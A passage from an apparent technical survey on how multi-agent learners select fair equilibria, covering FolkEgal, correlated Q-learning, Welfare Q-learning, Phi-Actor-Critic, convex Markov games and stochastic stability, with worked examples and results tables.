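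Otherwise the algorithm searches between the two favourites for the point where the gains are equal. Suppose the best joint plans give gains of (0, 10), (6, 8), (9, 4) and (10, 0), and the algorithm has found only the first and last.

1. These two have the same score at w = 1/2. Solving the joint problem with that weight gives (6, 8), which scores 7 against their 5. Agent 2 gains more than agent 1 under this plan, so it replaces (0, 10).
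2. The plans (6, 8) and (10, 0) tie at w = 2/3. The joint problem now gives (9, 4), which favours agent 1 and replaces (10, 0).
3. The plans (6, 8) and (9, 4) tie at w = 4/7. No plan scores higher at this weight, so no mixture of plans can do better than the straight line between these two.

The agents therefore alternate, using (6, 8) in five rounds out of seven and (9, 4) in the other two. Each gains an average of about 6.86 per round. FolkEgal enforces this schedule with a threat that each agent will switch to the punishing strategy if the other deviates. If the best equal gain from cooperating is close to zero, the agents play their safest strategies instead.

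In this example, the largest-sum and largest-product criteria would both select (6, 8) in every round. Finding the largest sum requires solving only one joint problem, with w = 1/2, provided the solution leaves neither agent below its security value. A search much like FolkEgal's would find the largest product. At each new plan, it would compare w x₁ with (1 − w) x₂, instead of comparing the gains x₁ and x₂, and move towards agent 2's favourite if w x₁ is larger.

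### Why the search takes few steps

Solving each joint problem also rules out some payoffs. In the example, the first two solutions show that neither agent can gain more than 10. Any pair of payoffs better than a mixture of (0, 10) and (10, 0) must therefore lie in the triangle with corners at those points and (10, 10), which has an area of 50. The remaining triangle has an area of 8 after the first search step and 1 after the second.

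Munoz de Cote and Littman prove that every step at least halves the area. They also show that stopping early costs at most the square root of twice the remaining area, measured in the smaller of the two gains. If the first triangle has area A, the number of steps needed for a precision of ε is therefore at most about

log₂(2A / ε²).

With payoffs up to 100, A is at most 10,000, so 28 steps are enough for a precision of 0.01. Making the answer ten times more precise adds about seven steps.

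### Results on grid games

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm on five small games in which two players walk across a grid towards goals worth 100. Each step subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, or 10 in the asymmetric game. A round ends when either player reaches a goal, so both can score only if they arrive at the same time. The comparison method, a relative of correlated Q-learning, computes a correlated equilibrium separately at each state. The table gives the two players' payoffs, including what they get if both play their safest strategies.

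| Game | Both play safe | State-by-state correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the compromise game, both players do better under FolkEgal, so all three criteria favour its result. The prisoner's dilemma has a shared goal in the centre and a private goal for each player further away. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected the players to walk to their private goals and use the centre only as a threat. FolkEgal found a slightly better strategy, in which one player goes to the shared goal but waits beside it until the other is ready to score too, and the players take turns in this role.

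In Chicken, both players want to use the same central path. The state-by-state method gives it to player 1 and sends player 2 through a side passage that is often blocked. Under FolkEgal, the player who takes the centre waits for the other. Compared with the state-by-state method, player 1 loses 4.7 and player 2 gains 39.9, so the total and the minimum both rise. The product of gains also rises, because the state-by-state method gave player 2 no more than it would get if both played safe.

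The comparison is closest in the asymmetric game, where player 1 gains 5.1 from the switch to FolkEgal and player 2 loses 4.9. FolkEgal clearly raises the minimum payoff, but it raises the product of the payoffs by only about 2 percent and hardly changes their total. It uses the state-by-state solution in about nine rounds out of ten. In the rest, player 2 steps aside, and the payoffs are 85 for player 1 and −10 for player 2.

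That second plan has a slightly larger total, 75 against 74.3, so under the utilitarian criterion the players would use it as often as they could without pushing player 2 below its security value of 0. Player 1 would then average about 74.9 and player 2 would average 0, for a total only half a point higher than under FolkEgal. Under the Nash criterion, they would average about 37.4 and 36.9, almost the same as the egalitarian split.

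The state-by-state method makes no use of threats that carry over from one round to the next, so it has fewer equilibria to choose from than FolkEgal. These results therefore don't show that FolkEgal is better at choosing from the same set. Munoz de Cote and Littman tried versions of the state-by-state method with different criteria for selecting an equilibrium at each state, and all gave identical results.

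### When the agents don't know the payoffs

FolkEgal needs to know the rules and payoffs in advance. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) studies two agents who have to learn the payoffs as they play. Rewards are random and neither agent knows their averages at the start, but both see every action and reward. The paper defines regret as how much less an agent earns than it would have earned at the egalitarian solution from the first round.

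The agents explore optimistically. They keep a range of plausible values for each average reward, assume the highest, and play the egalitarian solution of the resulting game. The solution never needs more than two cells of the payoff table, so an agent can find it by checking every pair. Both agents run the same algorithm on the same data, so they arrive at the same plan. They coordinate without messages by always playing the cell furthest behind its planned frequency and breaking ties in an agreed order.

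After T rounds, each agent's regret is at most on the order of T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Tossou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order. A single agent learning which of several actions gives the highest reward can keep its regret to the order of √T. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

Learning is harder here because a tiny error about one player's payoff can greatly change what the other should get. Suppose one cell gives payoffs of (0.5, 1) and all the others give (0.5, 0.5), except that one of the others may give (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε). Both players' security values are 0.5. If no cell has the extra ε, the best choice is (0.5, 1), because player 1 can't gain anything and player 2 may as well have the larger payoff. If one does, the egalitarian criterion selects (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε), and player 2 loses almost 0.5 so that player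 1 can gain ε.

The agents have to find out whether the bonus exists. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, and player 2 loses half a unit in each trial if there is no bonus. If there is a bonus and the agents don't look for it, player 1 loses εT over T rounds. When ε is about T^(−1/3), both losses are about T^(2/3). Agents that maximize the sum of payoffs don't need to know about a small bonus in this game, since (0.5, 1) has the larger total either way. Tossou and colleagues left open whether agents can learn the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions with similar guarantees.

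The upper bound also has a large constant. When each agent has two actions and rewards run from 0 to 1, the bound's main term allows an average loss of about 0.46 per round after a million rounds and 0.05 after a billion. The agents may do much better in practice, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Tossou and colleagues also give a safe strategy whose regret, measured from the security value, is on the order of √T against any opponent. However, an agent has to be told whether it faces a copy of itself or an arbitrary opponent. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later algorithm, FCL, that removes two of the earlier method's restrictions. FCL works in Markov games whose dynamics are unknown at first, and it deters partners from using algorithms that don't pursue the egalitarian solution.

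### Three or more players

With three players, two of them have to punish the third together, and computing the harshest punishment is NP-hard. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves this using the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. In its game, each punisher names a point and a colour. The third player scores if it guesses a point that one of them named, or if the two colours show that the punishers aren't following a valid colouring. With n points, the punishers can hold the third player's expected score to 1/n only if a valid colouring exists, so computing the harshest punishment would also solve the colouring problem.

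Borgs and colleagues show that finding any equilibrium at all is hard, even if an algorithm uses milder threats. They take a two-player game and add a spectator. In each round, the spectator names one player and an alternative action, and collects from that player whatever the player would have gained by taking that action. The players can keep the spectator from profiting only if they play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game, which computer scientists believe is intractable.

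If the punishers share a signal that the deviator can't see, a linear programme finds the harshest punishment. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows how the punishers can create such a signal themselves. After a deviation, they use their moves in the game to exchange a random number protected by public-key encryption, then use it to coordinate a punishment the deviator can't predict. The method finds approximate equilibria in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, provided the deviator can't break the encryption.

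Andersen and Conitzer's simpler algorithm tries random punishments until it finds an outcome that every player prefers to being punished. If all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, even a crude punishment in a large game limits a player to about 0.5, and in a two-player game nearly a quarter of outcomes give both players more than that. The algorithm was faster than linear programming on 8 of 18 families of two-player games, and did worst where the players' interests were almost opposed. But it stops at the first stable outcome it finds, so it doesn't select a fair one.

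*Value-Set Iteration* (2025) computes optimal correlated equilibria of Markov games with many players, allowing behaviour to depend on the history of play. This makes the problem easier, because finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard if strategies may depend only on the current state. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) also treats Markov games, and selects equilibria either for total payoff or for fairness between players.

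### Detecting and punishing deviations

A threat works only if the players can tell that someone deviated and who it was. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) describes these as separate conditions, and both can fail when agents see only noisy signals of each other's actions. FolkEgal avoids part of the problem because its joint plans don't need to randomise, so any unexpected move is a deviation. But if two agents in the prisoner's dilemma threaten to defect forever after any defection, and there is a one percent chance in each round that one of them mistakes cooperation for defection, their cooperation will last 100 rounds on average before an innocent agent is punished forever. An agent with a different idea of fairness can set off the same punishment without intending to cheat.

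Milder punishments limit the damage from mistakes but deter less. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, punishes a single defection for only one round. Garrido-Merchán calculates that it sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the punishment is permanent defection.

Punishing can also hurt the punisher. In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside, so a player who punishes by refusing to move loses its own 78.7 as well. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a threat may be empty, because a player who has to carry it out might prefer not to. The usual remedy is to punish for a limited time and then return to the schedule. A limited punishment doesn't lower the punisher's payoff if players care only about long-run averages, but it does if they discount the future.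 The running example doesn't have this problem, because its two punishing strategies together form the randomising equilibrium, so neither player gains by abandoning its own.

A program with a fixed policy will carry out its threat even when doing so harms its principal. The threat is therefore credible if the other side knows the policy, but the principal is harmed whenever the threat is triggered, even by mistake.

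Agents that can abandon one partner for another may escape punishment altogether. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) looks for the mildest deterrent that works in this case. One deterrent is to begin every new relationship with a few bad rounds, which honest agents must also go through. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheats and leaves gains 2, then loses 2, or slightly less after discounting, in each opening round of mutual defection with its next partner. One such round is therefore not quite enough to deter cheating, but two are if the discount factor is at least 0.62.

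Agents can also learn when to punish, rather than being given a precomputed threat. Earlier work on learning agents often just added a punishing action to the available moves. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains agents to adjust their punishments to promote cooperation. Cooperation alone doesn't determine how the gains are divided, since the lopsided schedule in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on punishment.

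## Writing the criterion into reinforcement learning

Munoz de Cote and Littman's FolkEgal algorithm for repeated games must be given the rules and payoffs before it starts. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually discover these through play, so a designer who wants the agents to reach a particular equilibrium has to build the criterion for choosing it into the way they learn. Early methods applied the criterion separately at every state. That can make agents miss outcomes that are better for all of them, so many later methods apply it to each agent's total reward instead.

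### Correlated Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action in that state and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the agent moves the entry for its latest action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the next state.

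With two players there may be no single best entry, because the combination of actions that is best for one may be bad for the other. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald and Hall, 2003) uses a correlated equilibrium instead. Each player i has its own table Q_i, with an entry for each state and combination of actions, and the players share their tables. One step of learning goes as follows.

1. In state s, the players take a combination of actions a. Everyone observes all the actions, all the rewards and the next state s′.
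2. The players treat their table entries for s′ as the payoffs of a one-shot game.
3. A linear programme finds the correlated equilibrium of that game with the highest score on a chosen objective.
4. Player i's expected payoff at this equilibrium becomes V_i(s′), the value of the next state to that player.
5. Each player updates its entry by the rule

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q_i(s, a) + η (r_i + γ V_i(s′)),

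where r_i is its reward, γ the discount factor and η a small learning rate. The players then draw their next actions from the equilibrium's lottery, apart from occasional random moves to explore.

Only step 3 uses the selection criterion. Greenwald and Hall tried four objectives. Suppose the entries for the next state are the payoffs of the running example.

| Objective | What the players do | Payoffs |
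|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Both choose B | 4, 1 |
| Largest minimum | Both choose S | 2, 2 |
| Largest maximum | Both choose B | 4, 1 |
| Own payoff | Player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses S | 0, 0 |

In the own-payoff version, each player picks the equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it, so the players may end up playing parts of different equilibria. The Nash product was not one of the four objectives, but it could replace them at step 3 because its logarithm is concave.

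### Results in the grid games

Greenwald and Hall tested the method on small grids where two players walk towards goals. In grid game 2, both players want to go through the middle, because a barrier on the side route stops half of all attempts to pass. All four versions of the method, even the one that maximises the lower score, ended with one player scoring about 100 and the other about 50. Tossing a coin for the middle route would have given each player about 75 on average.

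Grid game 3 separated the versions more clearly.

| Method | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Largest sum | 116, 116 |
| Largest minimum | 117, 117 |
| Largest maximum | 125, 100 |
| Own payoff | repeated collisions |
| Plain Q-learning | 100, 125 |

Plain Q-learners, which each treat the other agent as part of the environment, reached an unequal outcome with a total of 225. The sum and minimum versions raised both the total and the lower of the two scores. This game doesn't help a designer choose between those two criteria, because they led to almost the same result. The minimum version's total was one point higher even though the sum version is the one designed to maximize the total, which suggests that the difference is due to chance.

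The collisions show why the method needs something close to a central solver. Finding the equilibrium at step 3 requires every player's table, and so every player's rewards. The players also have to break ties the same way. In the symmetric concert game, every lottery between the two concerts has the same sum, so two players who each ran the sum version privately could end up at different concerts. Finally, they need a shared signal to draw from the lottery. Some learning rules avoid these requirements, but they don't solve for an equilibrium at each state.

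### Why value tables are not enough

Correlated Q-learning is now mainly of historical interest. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in a report also called *Correlated Q-Learning*, proved that certain versions converge to correlated equilibria in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in common-interest games, where all players receive the same rewards. Neither kind of game contains a bargaining problem, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same payoffs and players with common interests rank the equilibria alike.

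Outside these classes, the method can fail even in tiny games. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman give a two-state example in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. The player choosing can either keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Who chooses | Rewards for keeping | Rewards for sending |
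|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send too. But if player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep. Then player 2 also prefers to keep, which makes player 1 want to send again. In the one equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current state, player 1 sends two thirds of the time and player 2 sends five twelfths of the time.

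The tables don't contain enough information to find this equilibrium. At the equilibrium, player 1 expects a total of 4 in state 1 whether it keeps or sends, while player 2 expects 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if it sends. These entries don't show that player 1 must send exactly two thirds of the time. Sending raises player 2's total without lowering player 1's, so the sum objective selects sending every time. By the same reasoning, it has player 2 keep every time in state 2. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 would rather send too, so the criterion's choices are not an equilibrium.

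Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same table entries and a different equilibrium. So no rule that uses only these entries can find the right equilibrium in both games. They propose accepting a cycle instead, in which the players move through a fixed list of policies in step with a shared clock. In randomly generated games with simultaneous moves, the sum version settled into such a cycle about 99% of the time. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of eight selection methods settled on a single policy.

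A cycle of this kind is an equilibrium, but its total payoffs may not score well on the criterion used to produce it. This problem is separate from convergence and arises even when a single program controls both players.

### Fair in every round, worse overall

Suppose a game lasts two rounds, and in each round the players can receive payoffs of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). A rule that maximises the lower payoff in each round, and must choose one option without randomising, picks (1, 1) twice, for a total of (2, 2). If the players instead take (3, 0) in one round and (0, 3) in the other, they get (3, 3). Both are better off, but each has to accept a round that looks unfair by itself.

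The product has the same problem. It is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for either lopsided option, so choosing round by round again leads to (2, 2), which has a product of 4, compared with 9 for the better plan.

This problem doesn't arise with sums, because the total over the game is the sum of the totals in each round. Ju and colleagues explain that maximising the sum of several agents' rewards is equivalent to a single-agent problem whose reward is that sum. The Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, therefore still holds. It fails for the minimum and the product because they are not linear in the agents' payoffs. However, the sum treats (3, 0) and (0, 3) as equally good, so maximising it may pick the same one twice and leave one player with 6 and the other with nothing.

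### Randomising, remembering and planning ahead

One remedy is to randomise. Choosing between (3, 0) and (0, 3) by a fair coin toss gives each player 1.5 on average, so even a rule that evaluates each round separately will rank it above (1, 1). Over two rounds with separate tosses, each player gets 3 on average. But half the time the same player wins both tosses and gets 6, while the other gets nothing.

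| Plan | Average payoffs | Average of the smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) in both rounds | 2, 2 | 2 |
| A separate coin toss in each round | 3, 3 | 1.5 |
| (3, 0), then (0, 3) | 3, 3 | 3 |

Whether the coin tosses are better than (1, 1) twice depends on whether fairness concerns the players' average payoffs or what happens each time they play. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the second view because a policy can be fair on average but unfair in every run. But if two agents will meet thousands of times, the luck evens out and the average matters more.

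Randomising also fails when the chances to favour each player come at different times. Suppose the first round offers only the payoffs (3, 0) or (1, 1), and the second only (0, 3) or (1, 1). A rule that maximises the minimum and works backwards from the end, as correlated Q-learning does, selects (1, 1) in the second round even if lotteries are allowed. The totals for the first round's options are then (4, 1) and (2, 2), so it selects (1, 1) there too. Maximising the product leads to lotteries with average totals of about (3.38, 1.69). Of the three rules, only maximising the sum selects (3, 0) and then (0, 3), which gives both players a total of 3.

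Memory lets the agents compensate whoever has fallen behind. Fan and colleagues give an example where a program serves n users. First, one user chosen at random gets a reward of 1. The program then gives a reward of 1 to every user except one, whom it must choose. If it remembers who got the first reward, it leaves that user out and everyone ends with 1. If its choice depends only on the current state, it leaves out the right user one time in n, and otherwise somebody ends with nothing and the product of the users' rewards is zero. With ten users, the average product is 0.1 without memory and 1 with it.

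Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, keeps a running total of what each user has received. At each step, it adds the table's estimate of what each user will receive later, and takes the action whose combined payoffs score highest. Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but not that the resulting behaviour is optimal. The estimates of future rewards come from a rule that ignores the past, so they can be too pessimistic. In the two-round example, a version that used the minimum would estimate (1, 1) for the second round, so it would choose (1, 1) in the first and still end at (2, 2).

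Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm with the Nash product in a grid where a taxi serves several routes. Over 50 runs, it had the highest average Nash score of the methods compared and the second-highest total reward. A method that maximised a weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash score, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. In another test, an agent collected gold, gems and swords, each counting as a separate user's reward. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to fix this, the agent neglected gems instead. The Nash agent's behaviour hardly changed when they did the same.

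Finding the best policy of this kind is hard in general. Suppose the program hands out a list of indivisible items, one at each step, to users who value them differently. Each policy is then an allocation of the items, and even getting arbitrarily close to the largest product of the users' payoffs is NP-hard. This difficulty disappears if only average payoffs matter, because the program can then split items by lottery.

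### Optimising total rewards directly

The most general remedy is to optimise the whole policy instead of choosing state by state. Ju and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state at each step. An agent's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the agent's corresponding reward, so it is linear in the frequencies. The constraints that keep the frequencies consistent with the rules of the game are also linear.

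In the two-round game where all three options are always available, let a, b and c be the expected numbers of rounds with payoffs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Then a + b + c = 2, and the players' total payoffs are 3a + c and 3b + c. The smaller total is largest when a = b = 1 and c = 0, which gives each player 3. In general, maximising the sum of the players' totals, their minimum, the logarithm of their product or any other member of the alpha-fair family is a convex optimisation problem, solvable in polynomial time. Dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the summed frequency of all actions in that state then gives the policy.

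When there are too many states to list, a program can improve a policy by small steps. To increase the sum of logarithms, it follows

∇V₁/V₁ + ∇V₂/V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected total rewards and ∇ denotes the direction in which changing the policy raises them fastest. Dividing by the current total gives more weight to an agent that has little. Adding 1 to a total of 10 counts as much as adding 10 to a total of 100.

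Agents that don't know the rules have to learn them while they play. Ju and colleagues' algorithm, like Mandal and Gan's, learns optimistically. It keeps a range of plausible models of the game, plans with the most favourable one, and narrows the range after each episode. Regret here is the total shortfall in the criterion's score compared with the best policy. For games with H steps, S states, A actions, n agents and rewards from 0 to 1 at each step, Mandal and Gan prove the following bounds on regret after T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

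| Criterion | Regret is at most about | Any learner's regret can be at least about |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash product | n H^(n+1) S √(AT) | n (H/2)^n √(SAT) |

The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for both criteria. But the bounds for the product grow exponentially with the number of agents, while those for the minimum don't depend on that number.

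Much of this gap comes from the units. Each agent's total reward can be as high as H, so with ten steps and five agents the minimum can reach 10 and the product 100,000. If we divide each upper bound by the largest possible score, the bound for the product is only n times the bound for the minimum. Ju and colleagues measure regret in the sum of logarithms and get a bound that grows with n H² instead of H^(n+1). But their bound is also divided by the smallest total reward that any agent might receive, so it is a hundred times larger if that reward is 0.01 than if it is 1. The two results measure regret differently and can't be compared directly, so Mandal and Gan's table doesn't show that learning to follow the Nash criterion is hopeless with many agents.

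Mandal and Gan also consider agents who care about their total over all T episodes. An episode may then favour one agent if later episodes make up for it, as in the two-round example. Under this more lenient measure, another algorithm lowers the bound for the minimum by a factor of H.

These bounds assume one learner that controls every action. If each of n agents has A actions of its own, A^n replaces A in the upper bounds, so even the bound for the minimum grows exponentially with the number of agents.

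### Making the fair plan stable

A central learner can optimise any plan, including one that the agents would abandon if they had a choice. At the crossing described earlier, for example, either driver would abandon a plan in which both always yield. This doesn't matter if one principal controls both agents, but if the agents have different principals, each principal could gain by retraining its own agent to deviate.

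Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, change what the agents want. Agent i maximises

log V_i + λ × (the sum of log V_j over the other agents j),

where λ measures its altruism. At λ = 0 it is selfish, and at λ = 1 every agent maximises the Nash product. The logarithms apply to total rewards, which avoids the round-by-round problem. For a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Xu and colleagues calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It is

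λ = log(T/R) / log(R/S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone.

In the version used earlier, these payoffs are 3, 5 and 0. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so suppose we add 1 to every payoff. The threshold is then log(6/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.29. Adding 10 instead raises it to about 0.55, so the amount of altruism required depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Altruism also may not remove the bad equilibrium. With 1 added, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until λ reaches about 0.63. Between about 0.29 and 0.63, the agents face a stag hunt, which also has more than one equilibrium to choose from. A principal would also need a reason to deploy an altruistic agent, since a selfish one would do better against an altruistic partner.

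*Value-Set Iteration* looks for the best plan the agents will follow, without changing their preferences. For each state, its algorithm stores the set of all payoffs that some equilibrium can deliver from that state on, whereas correlated Q-learning stores a single value for each player. In the version of the two-round game where the players' opportunities come at different times, the set for the second round includes both (0, 3) and (1, 1). The algorithm can keep both while it works out the first round, so (3, 3) is still available when someone applies a criterion to the set for the whole game.

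Chris Murray and Geoffrey Gordon introduced this approach in 2007, but *Value-Set Iteration* is the first to prove that an approximate version works in a limited time. Its running time is polynomial in

(1 / (εδ(1 − γ)))^(n + 1),

where ε is the permitted loss of value, δ the most that an agent may gain by deviating and n the number of agents. With two agents and ε, δ and 1 − γ all equal to 0.1, this quantity is already a billion. For models small enough to analyse exactly, *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* adds correlated equilibria and a fairness criterion to PRISM-games, a program for verifying the behaviour of such systems. In its case studies, correlated equilibria were easier to compute than Nash equilibria and divided payoffs more evenly.

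Training in episodes of fixed length may also exclude the fair outcome from the agents' equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, agents have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. *Value-Set Iteration* includes a similar example where cooperation is an equilibrium of the endless game but not of any finite version.

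### Limiting each agent's regret

Neural networks can handle games that are far too large for tables, but a network trained only to maximise the sum of rewards may learn a plan that its own agents would abandon. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, add a limit on how much each agent could gain by deviating. An agent's swap regret measures what it would gain by consistently replacing one action with another, such as going whenever the signal tells it to yield. When no agent has any swap regret, the agents' play is a correlated equilibrium. The method maximises the sum of the agents' values subject to

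M_i ≤ δ for every agent i,

where M_i measures agent i's swap regret and δ is a small tolerance.

One network, the critic, estimates what each agent would have gained from each alternative action, so the game doesn't need to be replayed. If an agent's regret exceeds the limit, the penalty on that regret rises until the policies change. The agents train with little penalty at first, because they can't estimate their regret for actions they have never tried.

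Lee and colleagues tested the method in Harvest, a game where apples grow back faster if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. Over five runs, they compared the method with MAPPO and QMIX, two standard methods for training agents together. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents collect the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent collects everything.

| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Total × (1 − Gini) |
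|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 | 0.26 | 99.4 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 | 95.5 |
| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 | 59.3 |

Phi-Actor-Critic collected the most, as expected of a method that maximises the sum, but MAPPO divided what it collected more evenly. Phi-Actor-Critic's lead over MAPPO on the combined score is smaller than the variation between MAPPO's runs.

In a chasing game, the method cut the difference between the agents' regrets from more than 2,000 to 54. But its mean reward was 12.6, compared with 227.7 for MAPPO. Lee and colleagues interpret the large differences in regret as a sign that some agents win at others' expense. Removing the penalty on regret raised total regret from 482 to 510 and lowered the mean reward from 12.6 to 10.9, changes well within the variation between runs.

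Lee and colleagues argue that the individual limits on regret also make outcomes fairer, because an agent that always gives way would have high regret. But at an exact equilibrium, an agent can give way and have no regret. In the running example, BB is an equilibrium, so player 2 has no regret there even though it gets only 1. The method's objective is utilitarian, so it selects BB, which has the largest sum. Limiting regret makes an outcome stable, but the division of the gains still depends on the objective.

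The method also reached mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where MAPPO tended towards defection. In any single round, each player would earn more by defecting, so cooperation can satisfy a strict limit on regret only if the players expect defection to reduce their later rewards.

### Fairness as part of each agent's goal

In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) let each agent have preferences about its long-run behaviour that are not a sum of rewards at each step. An agent's utility can be any continuous, concave function of its occupancy measure. Concavity means that mixing two patterns of behaviour is never worse than the average of the two. For instance, an agent could value variety or dislike being in one state more often than another. They prove that such games always have a Nash equilibrium in which each player uses a single policy, though that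 policy may randomise its actions.

The method searches for an equilibrium using exploitability, the most that any player could gain by changing its policy alone, which is zero at an equilibrium. Exploitability is slow to compute, so the method adjusts all the policies together to reduce an upper bound that is faster to compute. It requires a central program that knows the rules of the game, and it is not guaranteed to succeed.

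Temporary preferences can steer learning towards a better equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemp and colleagues gave the agents a bonus for visiting many different situations and gradually removed it. The bonus led the agents to experience mutual cooperation early on. By the end, they cooperated 73% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. Their average payoff was 0.47 each, compared with 0.33 for constant defection, the outcome two of the other methods reached.

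The fairness test used the symmetric concert game, in which matching choices give payoffs of (3, 2) or (2, 3). Both players' utilities included a penalty equal to the squared difference between how often they attended Bach together and how often they attended Stravinsky together. In all ten trials, the agents reached the same approximate equilibrium, with each choosing its favourite concert 60% of the time regardless of what had happened the day before. The rates at which they attended each concert together differed by no more than about 0.00002, and neither agent could gain more than 0.000025 by deviating.

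This is the randomising equilibrium of the original game, which gives each player only 1.2. The players attend each concert together on 24% of days and miss each other on the other 52%. Because the agents could observe the previous day's choices, they could have alternated between the concerts, which would have made attendance almost exactly as equal and given each of them about 2.5. The penalty discouraged unequal attendance but did nothing to favour alternating over the equilibrium in which they usually miss each other.

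## Learning rules that select a criterion without a central solver

Most methods for building a criterion into reinforcement learning need either a program with access to every agent's rewards or agents that share their value tables. Agents with different principals may lack both. A designer can still steer them towards a chosen equilibrium by setting how they explore. Random moves occasionally dislodge agents from any equilibrium, and the agents spend most of their time at the one they are dislodged from least often. If agents explore more when their payoffs are low, the payoffs determine which equilibrium that is.

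### Stochastic stability

Log-linear learning is a simple rule of this kind. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. It usually picks the action with the highest payoff, but it picks an action whose payoff is k lower about ε^k times as often, where ε is a small number that measures how noisy the choice is.

At BB in the running example, player 2 would lose 1 by switching to S, so it makes that mistake with probability about ε. Player 1 then does best to follow, and the pair arrives at SS. To leave SS, a player must lose 2, which happens with probability about ε². With ε = 0.1, the pair spends about 82% of its time at SS and 17% at BB. With ε = 0.01, it spends 98% of its time at SS, and this share approaches 100% as ε approaches zero. SS is therefore stochastically stable, meaning agents still spend a positive share of their time there as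 exploration becomes very rare.

A move's resistance is the power of ε in its probability. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the stable states in general, using a method Peyton Young published in 1993. For each state, we find the set of moves with the lowest total resistance that leads there from every other state. The states with the smallest total are stochastically stable. When there are only two equilibria, this means comparing the resistance to leaving each one.

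Log-linear learning selects the egalitarian equilibrium here only because both players get zero when their choices don't match, so a player who deviates loses its whole payoff. Suppose player 1 instead gets 1.5 when it chooses B and player 2 chooses S. Player 1 then loses only 0.5 by leaving SS, while player 2 still loses 1 by leaving BB, so BB becomes stable although the payoffs at BB and SS haven't changed. Risk dominance has the same defect, because it also depends on the payoffs from mismatched choices.

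### Bargaining conventions

Young applied stochastic stability to bargaining in another 1993 paper. Members of two populations, such as landlords and tenants, meet in pairs and each demand a share of a fixed sum. They respond to a sample of past demands and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, the populations spend almost all their time near the division with the largest Nash product, although no agent computes that product. A population that looks at larger samples than the other gets a larger share.

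To see where the product comes from, suppose two equally large populations play the running example and every mistake is now equally likely, however much payoff it loses. Members of population 1 prefer B if more than a third of population 2 chooses B, and members of population 2 prefer B if more than two thirds of population 1 does. The easiest way out of BB is for a third of population 1 to choose S by mistake, and the easiest way out of SS is for a third of population 2 to choose B by mistake. The two conventions are therefore equally stable, and their products are also equal.

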